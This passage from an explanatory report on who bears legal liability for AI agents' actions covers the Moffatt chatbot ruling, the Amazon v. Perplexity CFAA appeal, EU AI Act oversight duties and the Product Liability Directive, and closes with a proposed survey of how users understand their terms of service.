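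*Moffatt* shows that a tribunal can hold a company responsible for what a system it offers to the public says, even when nobody at the company chose the words. But it is a small-claims decision and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerns a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that a customer sent to do something.

### An agent that shops on Amazon

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is closer to the traveller's situation. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can do tasks such as finding a product on Amazon, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a district court found that the assistant might be breaking computer-access laws even when users had given it permission, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

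On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. It held that when a user gives the agent a task on Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits unauthorised access to computers (quoted in Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court considered the agent "a tool, not a person" for the purposes of that law, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

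So a user can be the one who "accessed" a website even though the agent decided which pages to open. This fits the view that a user's actions remain hers when she delegates the steps. But Ballard Spahr notes that the court relied partly on information from the screen passing through the user's own device. A court might decide differently if the agent ran entirely on a company's servers, even if the user typed the same request.

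The ruling concerned a temporary ban and Amazon's chances of winning under computer-access law, so it doesn't establish who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. The court sent the case back for further proceedings. Because Amazon's claims were against Perplexity, the court also didn't have to decide what a user would owe if her agent's access were illegal.

### European rules on oversight and defective products

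European Union law places more of the responsibility on companies. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. A related article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone who uses an agent to arrange a private trip has no such duty. Most of these requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

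The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect causes injury, damages property or destroys data that people don't use for work, the manufacturer must compensate them, even if nobody proves that it was careless. The directive could cover a deleted private inbox, but it wouldn't cover the cost of a missed flight, which is a purely financial loss. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law, and excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a business.

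Manufacturers can't use a contract to reduce this liability to the injured person, so a $100 cap would have no effect on such a claim. She may still receive less if she was partly at fault, which might include carelessly approving a harmful action as a user.

### What users think they have agreed to

It is unclear whether users know how much responsibility these rules give them. Treude suggests future research on how developers read and understand terms of service, and asks whether the promise that they "own" the output gives them a false sense of security.

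Existing studies are poor evidence of what people know about where law and contracts place responsibility. Developers in the survey by Ververs and colleagues said who ought to be accountable, but they may not know that some contracts require them to cover the provider's losses as well as fix their own code. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the mock jurors who initially assigned some fault to the AI may not have known that an AI can't be legally at fault.

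A useful survey would describe a specific loss, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, and ask users who would have to pay, how much and why. Researchers could then compare the answers with the terms those users had accepted. The survey should ask separately who *ought* to pay, because a user who thinks the company should cover the loss may wrongly assume it has agreed to do so.
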